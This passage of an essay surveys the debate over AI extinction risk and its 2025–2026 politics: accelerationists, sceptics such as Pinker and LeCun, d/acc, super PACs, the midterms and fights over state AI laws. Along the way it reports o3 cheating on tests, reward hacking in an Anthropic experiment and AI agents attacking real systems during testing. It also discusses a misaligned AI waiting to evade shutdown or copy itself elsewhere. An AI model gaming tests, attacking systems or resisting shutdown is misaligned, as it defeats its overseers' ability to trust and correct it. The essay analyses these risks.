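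At the real death rate of about 0.75%, waiting a year loses only 0.6 points. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%, which takes around 11 years. The best delay would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years rather than months.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a superintelligent system to study. In many of his scenarios, he therefore recommends getting there quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before wide release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan requires a developer or government able to enforce the pause when competitors want to release. It also treats release as the dangerous moment, but the Claude models attacked real systems while people were still testing them.

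He also leaves out future generations. In 2003 he had argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk, because so many future lives depend on it. When he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that an overall judgement would have to include factors the paper omits. He told critics in comments on the paper that the focus on existing people was one possible component of a fuller ethical view, and agreed that people also care about their children and about the world not ending.

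*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which is earlier and independent, reached a less extreme result. It calls it surprising how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and raises the worry that selfish people who wanted to live longer would accept much more. Häggström is harsher in *Full speed ahead*, where he calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and writes that at 58 he fears AI may kill him before he reaches 65. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but Häggström can't refuse a risk that an AI company imposes on everyone.

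### Optimists who don't call for acceleration

Many people think AI catastrophe is unlikely without sharing accelerationist beliefs about the will of the universe or the view that regulation is murder. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in their 2019 essay *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people expect intelligent machines to want power because humans do. In their view, the drive to dominate evolved in social animals that competed for food and mates. Machines have no such history, so they would not have the drive unless someone built it in.

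This answers stories about resentful robots well, but the misalignment argument requires only that staying switched on helps with almost any aim. LeCun replies that designers can build in safeguards and correct them when they fail. But developers can't yet write a reliable score even for programming exercises, as o3's cheating showed. LeCun would add that o3 is a language model, and that he expects human-level AI to come from a different design whose goals and limits engineers set directly. Nobody can test that claim until such a system exists.

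In 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* that developers have far more power over an AI system than parents or governments have over people. Developers can read and change every number inside the system, run it thousands of times in invented situations, and reset it. Training also adjusts the whole system towards whatever earns reward. Belrose and Pope argued that if part of a model were being used to plot murder in secret, training would tend to reuse that part for something that improved the model's performance. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

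The evidence since then partly supports them. In Anthropic's experiment on cheating, a small change to the instructions removed most of the model's other misbehaviour. But the model had learned to misbehave because training, which shapes models powerfully, rewarded the wrong thing. And although developers can change every number in a model, they don't know which ones to change to correct its behaviour.

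In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Melanie Mitchell doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values such as the wrongness of killing everyone. A very capable system would certainly understand those values, but that does not mean it would care about them. For example, o3 cheated even though it could recognise that this was not what the user wanted.

### Could people refuse to build it or switch it off?

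Many sceptics think people would stop a dangerous system long before it could kill them. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, wrote in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the doomsday scenarios require humans brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in their essay on the illusion of existential risk that people would have many chances to intervene, because AI depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs.

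Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The argument is that a catastrophe would have to pass a series of points at which people could prevent it. They could decline to build the system, refuse to connect it to anything important, notice its misbehaviour in tests, or cut its power. Proponents conclude that the catastrophe won't happen, because people would surely act at one of these points.

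The argument is right about present systems. People can switch off any AI model that exists today, and the testers who found the hacking incidents changed their procedures. People have also chosen not to build things they could have built. No country is known to have cloned a human, although scientists have cloned many other mammals since Dolly the sheep in 1996.

However, people who have a chance to stop a dangerous system may not take it. Suppose there are five checkpoints and each would stop 80% of dangerous systems. If they fail independently, only 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about one system in 3,000, gets through all five. But commercial pressure could weaken every checkpoint at once. A company racing its competitors builds the system, connects it early, shortens the tests and hesitates to turn off its main source of income. If the pressure disabled all five checkpoints in one case out of ten,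 at least a tenth of dangerous systems would get through.

The last checkpoint is also the weakest. If Yudkowsky is right that a misaligned system would wait until it could win, people might try to shut it down only after they had come to depend on it or it had copied itself elsewhere. Hospitals and banks already find it hard to work for a day without their computers. This doesn't show that people would fail to intervene, and the checkpoint argument is a good reason to reject claims that catastrophe is certain. But Pinker's sceptic relies on governments and companies to stop in time, so the argument can't reassure an accelerationist who opposes every rule that would create a checkpoint and wants nobody to have the power to stop them.

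### Pinker against Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks such events reward put-downs more than truth. He accepted that AI has real dangers but repeated that most extinction scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximiser. Alexander answered in October, and Pinker published a much longer reply in November.

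The two sides disagree first about what intelligence is. Pinker sees it as a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow until a machine knows everything. Richard Hanania, who published an e-mail exchange with him as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, had similarly argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

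Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his own argument needs no theory of intelligence. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point models will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this just below the human level. He also points out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, that researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates, and that the AI models that translate best also tend to write and forecast best.

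Alexander's view fits the record better. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* describes an exchange in 2022 in which Pinker's side was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and the other side by its abilities. One of the blunders was failing to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 could do. In 2023 Pinker doubted that ChatGPT would improve exponentially, and three years later an OpenAI model solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

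Pinker's point about experiments still holds. Thought alone can't replace a drug trial or reveal how a foreign army will react, so a superintelligence would sometimes have to wait for results. That makes a sudden takeover harder, though it wouldn't stop a system that took the time to run thousands of experiments. The models' uneven abilities also support his argument a little. The same generation of models that solved the mathematics problem produced designs for AI tests that METR's staff found useless.

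They also disagree about motives. The summary of a podcast interview with Pinker in Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, raises the question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Pinker, like LeCun, has long answered that it does not, because intelligence is the ability to reach goals and doesn't determine what the goals are. Alexander can fully accept this, because if intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals, it doesn't guarantee good ones either. The worry is about which goals a system gets from training. The hacking incidents bear out that worry, but not the fear that machines will seek power for its own sake.

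They also disagree about long arguments and the probabilities attached to them. In a passage reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that believers pile one dubious assumption on another in their abstract reasoning. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker notes that Alexander, one of its authors, puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

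The satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) awards Pinker a point for calling such probability estimates "moods with decimal points". Pinker deserves the point, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave against such estimates. But "preposterous" also expresses a very low probability, and Pinker has no better data to support it. Attacking the most detailed scenario also does not address the other routes to disaster.

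Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. Pinker therefore disagrees with Andreessen on policy, even though both ridicule the same scenarios.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to keep what he liked about accelerationism and drop the rest. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does great harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind that outcompetes humans, and he put the chance of doom at about 10%.

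Buterin's answer was to choose which technologies to speed up, favouring those that mainly help people protect themselves over those that mainly help attackers. He called this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Better air filters and early detection of new viruses make a pandemic less likely, whoever tries to start one. Secure software protects against both human hackers and misaligned AI. He also likes tools that let large groups check doubtful claims without giving a government or company the power to decide what is true.

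The idea addresses the weakness in the case for decentralised power, because spreading AI widely is much safer if one attacker can't do much harm. It would also help with some present harms. Patching software, for example, protects a company against ordinary thieves as well as rogue AI, so the work would be useful even if superintelligence never came.

Choosing defensive technology is hard, partly because the same technology can help attackers. A system that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, and researchers who study how viruses spread may learn how to make one spread faster. Defences must also be in place everywhere, because an attacker needs only one gap. Nobody knows what would defend people against a system much more intelligent than they are. Better filters would block one of its weapons, but it could look for another.

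Buterin accepted that defence might not be enough. In January 2025 he proposed that governments make developers, owners and users of AI legally liable for harm, and prepare a way to slow everyone down if liability failed. Large AI chips would need permission each week from three international bodies to keep running. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two to give people time to prepare.

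Verdon would see this as the central control he opposes. Buterin tried to limit that control by designing the permission to apply to all the chips or none, so that no government could switch off only its enemies' chips. The plan would still require the United States and China to trust the same off switch, and companies would have to build it into the chips before anyone needed it.

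## How has the contest between the camps played out in politics?

Buterin's plan requires that someone be able to stop an AI company. In November 2023, the month he first set out d/acc, OpenAI already had an arrangement meant to make that possible, but it failed within five days.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its structure, according to eNCA, was meant to give researchers, not investors, the final say over the technology. The non-profit's board kept control even after the company took billions of dollars from Microsoft. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors pressed for his return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. The company soon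 reinstated Altman, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Accelerationists celebrated this as a defeat for the people they call doomers. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, said the board's "religion" had put AI's benefits at risk. eNCA still describes the dismissal as a coup by safety-focused colleagues.

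The record only partly supports that reading. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about three days during the crisis, wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the episode blamed a breakdown of trust. But Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, so safety was part of the dispute even if nobody had proposed slowing anything down.

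Whatever the directors' reasons, they had the legal right to decide but could not make their decision last. That gave people who wanted to restrain AI companies more reason to turn to governments, and accelerationists more reason to win them over.

### Access to the White House

In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Donald Trump. They objected to the Biden administration's policies on cryptocurrency, tax and AI. After the election Trump put David Sacks in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, became a White House adviser on AI.

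Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quotes *The Washington Post* describing two years of "extraordinary access", during which the administration rolled back regulations and weakened oversight. In July 2025 the White House published a plan to remove rules that slowed AI and to speed up permits for data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. It also supported attempts to override state AI laws. After revoking Biden's order on AI in January 2025, Trump took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

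Access to Trump is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because he may have needed little persuading. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, calls him an accelerationist "from the start" and lists what attracted him to AI, including a race with China, huge construction projects and a rising stock market. Sacks and Andreessen probably influenced the details of his AI policy more than its overall direction.

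The government also took steps that don't fit a belief that the state should stay out of AI. The Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and the government temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models.

### Two networks and a primary in New York

Accelerationists also wanted a friendly Congress. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that it started with around $100 million. Its biggest donors include Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

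A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections. The condition may make little difference if the gift frees other donations for campaigning.

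The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a U.S. House seat. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

Leading the Future kept Bores, a critic, out of Congress, but he finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Public First lost despite outspending Leading the Future by nearly two to one. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

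Both networks then became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

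### Seven days in September

By the start of the general election campaign, the argument over extinction had reached the president. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their testing after the summer's hacking incidents.

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on the first stage of model training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that he denied they were a "marketing stunt".

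Coxon's argument was more careful than the phrase that became famous. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

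Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. The percentage was only a personal estimate. His statement about the lack of a plan is more useful evidence, because he was in a good position to know what plans Anthropic had.

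Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher caused such a stir with a warning that others had been publishing for years. He suggests the warning may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about AI. The summer's incidents probably added to the reaction, because Coxon was describing companies whose models had just attacked real systems. Geoffrey Hinton also lent his authority, telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

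On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He said that progress must slow "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He also wanted independent auditors to check AI companies. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet, and he cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July.

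Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should slow. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that all four statements came within nine hours. Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness", and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Putting the agreement into practice is harder, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out.

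Trump refused to help, and on Monday 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That day he also telephoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia while Huang was being interviewed on stage, and told the audience of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over".

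Basu thinks Trump was adding his own grievances to a story already popular among his allies in Silicon Valley. Sacks had spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and he and his podcast co-hosts had suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election.

But Trump's version contradicts Sacks's. Sacks thinks the companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, they can't have asked for them out of greed. Trump also boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests he thought AI companies needed some control.

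### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

The chief executives' dispute with the president was brief. About five weeks before the election, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and others went to the White House to support Trump's "Super Intelligence" agenda, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026). Altman had called for a slowdown less than three weeks earlier.

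The *Washington Examiner* reported that on 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

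Trump's language changed much more than his position on law. In September he dismissed the danger. By November he accepted that AI needed managing, but he still opposed the kind of binding rules that Amodei and Altman had said they wanted.

Trump announced the task force a month before the election, so his party's defeat cannot have caused that step, although worrying polls could have. The warnings, the executives' visit and advice from security officials are also possible causes, and the public record doesn't establish which of them influenced him. His change of position doesn't show that the warnings were correct, because he gave no new evidence about AI systems either when he called the danger a hoax or when he accepted guardrails.

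### What the election settled

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. Some reports gave a figure of $250 million, but that total includes $170 million from cryptocurrency, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The table lists some of the races that drew AI money, using figures from Stan and from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

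| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8m for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1m for Mike Rogers, Republican | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
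| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |

White gives a lower figure for South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million.

The results are poor evidence for Public First's claim that they dealt "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, because most Republicans lost whichever side of the AI industry had backed them. A national swing to the Democrats explains the pattern more simply. Counting victories would be just as misleading, since much of Leading the Future's general-election spending went to safe seats. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million, and Altman said in October that AI money in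 politics was clearly not working.

Data centres got far more attention than extinction. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them, nearly five times what AI super PACs spent on congressional races. Democrats paid over three-quarters of the advertising money, according to Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

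The opposition was mostly about electricity bills and water. Clayton Tucker, who became the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, said that ranchers everywhere feared for their water supplies. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

Resistance came from the right as well. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed any moratorium on data centres until his Republican opponent pressured him into changing his mind. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had proposed in December 2025 that local governments be able to block data centres. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, agree on few other subjects, but Sanders wanted a national halt to data centres and Bannon had signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

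Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. That may be true in some races, but the Associated Press notes that data centres were not among most voters' top issues. Industry figures saw the vote as anti-Trump rather than anti-technology, according to an Ars Technica report cited by LampLighter (2026) in *Big Tech*. This could explain the congressional results, but it is less convincing for ballot measures specifically about data centres. Those measures may not reflect wider opinion, however, because people are most likely to force a vote where opposition is already strong.

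The results will probably affect policy. Data Center Watch, which tracks the subject for an AI security firm, found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centres, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Such measures could slow AI by limiting computing power. But a county that refuses a data centre may only move it to the next county, and a ban on construction doesn't require anyone to test a model. Voters' objections to a data centre's water use also don't show whether they think people can control a superintelligence.

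### What happened to e/acc?

Accelerationists had more political power in 2025 than ever before, but by 2026 people who had followed e/acc online were calling it largely dead. They saw few accounts still using the label and heard little about it on popular technology podcasts. These are impressions, and a count of posts over time would be better evidence.

One explanation is that AI became ordinary. In 2023 enthusiasm for AI marked someone as a rebel, but by 2026 many people used it at work and worried about losing their jobs to it. Another is that the movement ran out of demands once the White House adopted its main one.

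404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* presents the alliance with Trump as a disaster that effective accelerationists brought on themselves. "Decel" is their insult for someone who wants to slow technology down. The word seems to fit some of Trump's decisions, even though he called the danger a hoax. The ban on Anthropic's model slowed a leading developer, and in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers, whom AI companies often recruit abroad. The alliance also tied the industry to an unpopular president. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Democrats attacked AI, data centres and large technology companies in their victory speeches.

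A rival interpretation is that e/acc's aims survived in industry lobbying. The clearest link is Andreessen, who named Guillaume Verdon a "patron saint" in 2023 and later became one of Leading the Future's largest donors. But Leading the Future promotes only part of e/acc's doctrine. It campaigns for light regulation, not for machines that replace humanity, and its support for national rules that override state laws fits poorly with Verdon's distrust of central control.

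Andreessen's firm would have had good financial reasons to oppose regulation even without e/acc. The shared aims are well documented, but there is little evidence that e/acc caused the lobbying. The movement may have mattered more as a source of slogans and confidence for people who already wanted the same policies.

### Divisions inside the companies

The people who build AI fit less and less well into these camps. OpenAI's president finances a campaign for light regulation, while its chief executive has called for a slowdown. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, took a formal role in Trump's administration and then supported Amodei's essay.

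Employees have also diverged from their leaders. After the election, workers at OpenAI, Meta and other companies noticed how little their executives said about it, according to Newsroom America. Some worried about laws against data centres and about how their companies would deal with a Democratic Congress.

Some researchers had raised a more serious worry before the election. The Associated Press reported that two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon, whose fear led him to leave the industry. Hubinger, one of those who backed him, shared that fear but stayed at a company that he believes "is trying its best", as Stanciuc quotes him.

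A company with such doubts could keep its strongest models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but the company could still use them to build more capable ones. It would not make the models safe either, since the summer's attacks on real systems happened during testing. Both companies accept in principle that safety may require delay. Anthropic has promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict, and Altman wrote that pacing would be "well worth this cost".

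These researchers have worked on the technology themselves, so their doubts are better evidence about the danger than an election result or a president's posts. But a few public statements do not show how many of their colleagues agree.

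## How could people worried about different harms work together?

People can oppose an AI policy together without agreeing about what makes AI dangerous. In 2025, campaigners for children, workers, civil rights and AI safety joined many conservatives and twice stopped Congress from blocking state AI laws.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban said a patchwork of state rules would hold the industry back and help China. Sam Altman told senators that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of regulations (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

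The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority only if its provisions affect spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, the ban's sponsor there, rewrote it as a condition of federal money for broadband and AI. The change backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Only $500 million of the money was new, but campaigners warned that states with AI laws could also lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme. That gave people who cared mainly about rural internet a reason to oppose the ban.

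Opponents of the ten-year AI moratorium included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. They wanted to protect different laws. In the committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, the research institute Data & Society defends rules against discriminatory software and landlords' use of algorithms to set rents. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, defends bans on pornographic deepfakes, and the Teamsters union speaks for workers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic objected that ten years was far too long because AI might change the world within two.

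Groups close to the AI safety community helped organise the campaign. Encode, which had co-sponsored California's SB 1047, worked with Americans for Responsible Innovation, Mothers Against Media Addiction and others on a letter from state lawmakers, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* reports that 260 lawmakers signed it.

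Cruz then offered a compromise to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee who wanted to keep her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. The ban would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and artists' rights, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. More than 130 organisations replied in a letter that a law written to restrict AI would burden it by design, so the exemption might protect almost nothing. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the civil rights group NAACP and dozens of organisations that work against child abuse and trafficking. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the letter appears to have changed Blackburn's mind.

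She abandoned the deal, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The margin exaggerates the victory, because party leaders who know they have lost sometimes let everyone vote with the winners. *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB* calls it a very close win, and Brown and O'Brien quote an advocate who said that only hours earlier the ban had looked likely to survive.

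Conservatives may have mattered more than the advocacy groups. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* reports that the activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show to attack an "AI amnesty" for large technology companies, and that Davis says he texted Trump urging him to stay neutral while David Sacks pressed for the ban. Winning also set back some of the coalition's members. IAPP reports that Blackburn's reversal angered the leaders of the committees that handle her bills on children's online safety and digital imitations, which made both bills less likely to pass.

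### What the coalition could not protect

That November, Republicans tried to add a similar ban to a defence bill. More than 250 organisations objected (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025), and Congress left the ban out. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Trump supporters such as Bannon, and left-wingers such as Bernie Sanders.

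Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law against discrimination by AI. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. The coalition had kept the states' power to regulate, but its members had no common view about how states should use it.

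Congress is considering what a national AI law should contain. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. On 19 November, one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed making its requirements a minimum, so that it would override only weaker state laws.

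### From stopping a law to asking for one

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement mentioned lost jobs and civil liberties as well as extinction, so nobody had to rank the dangers before signing. It left open who would judge the consensus and how anyone would enforce the ban, which are the questions most likely to split such a varied group.

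Twenty organisations signed a more specific letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). About half of them had also signed the letter that moved Blackburn. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen, which mostly work on present harms, joined the Center for AI Safety's political arm in describing the risks from advanced AI as "catastrophic and plausibly existential". The signatories asked for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could add to.

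Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971, soon went further. On 12 November it and other non-profits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and use company leaders' warnings about the threat to humanity as evidence.

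Under the main California statute, private plaintiffs can ask a judge to stop an unfair practice but cannot win damages. They must also show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert resources to counter the practice, so Public Citizen could qualify to sue. Persuading a judge to halt an industry over a harm that has not happened will be much harder. The suit could still be useful if it forces the companies to hand over internal documents about safety.

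The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun its own inquiry. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

The inquiry could help people worried about either kind of harm, but those worried about discrimination can't rely on the FTC. In July it proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this.

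### How rarely researchers engage with each other

Campaigners have cooperated more readily than researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied 3,555 papers, 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. They describe four ways in which one field can treat the other:

- Radical confrontation: trying to discredit the other side.
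- Disengagement: leaving its arguments alone.
- Compartmentalised coexistence: sharing a conference or a report but dividing the subjects and avoiding the disagreements.
- Critical bridging: joint work on shared problems that states disagreements openly instead of hiding them.

A language model scored each AI safety and AI ethics paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Of the 3,536 papers with a full text, 95.4% were classed as disengagement, 72 as coexistence, 59 as bridging and 32 as confrontation. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, and less likely to bridge.

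About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers mention the other field, usually in passing, so the 95.4% does not mean that researchers refuse to talk to each other. Someone fixing a technical fault in a robot's training may also have no reason to discuss hiring discrimination, but their paper would still count as disengaged.

The counts for the three rare groups are uncertain too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked every paper the model had first placed in one of them, but only 100 of those it had classified as disengaged. Even if all 100 were correct, up to about 3% of the disengaged papers could be misclassified. That is roughly 100 papers, compared with 163 in the three rare groups together.

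They found that both fields study systems whose decisions nobody can explain, tests that don't measure what they are supposed to, secrecy about training data, and malicious use. The fields overlap most directly on human values, when safety researchers' methods for training a model raise the question of whose values it should learn. They hardly ever overlap on technical robustness. About a fifth of disengaged papers deal with making models resist attacks, but none of the 59 bridging papers do.

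Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest several joint projects. One is to study how safeguards interfere with each other, since filters for toxic language can treat marginalised groups unfairly. Another is to examine what happens when many AI systems, each safe alone, fail together. Only six of the papers that engage with the other field discuss this. A third is to work on public oversight. Among the papers that bridge the fields, 13 of the 38 on safety discuss subjects such as audits and incident reports, but only one of the 21 on ethics does.

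Kasirzadeh also works for Google DeepMind, the kind of company that confrontational papers criticise. But she and Gyevnár accept that confrontation can expose whose evidence counts, and that some disagreements should remain.

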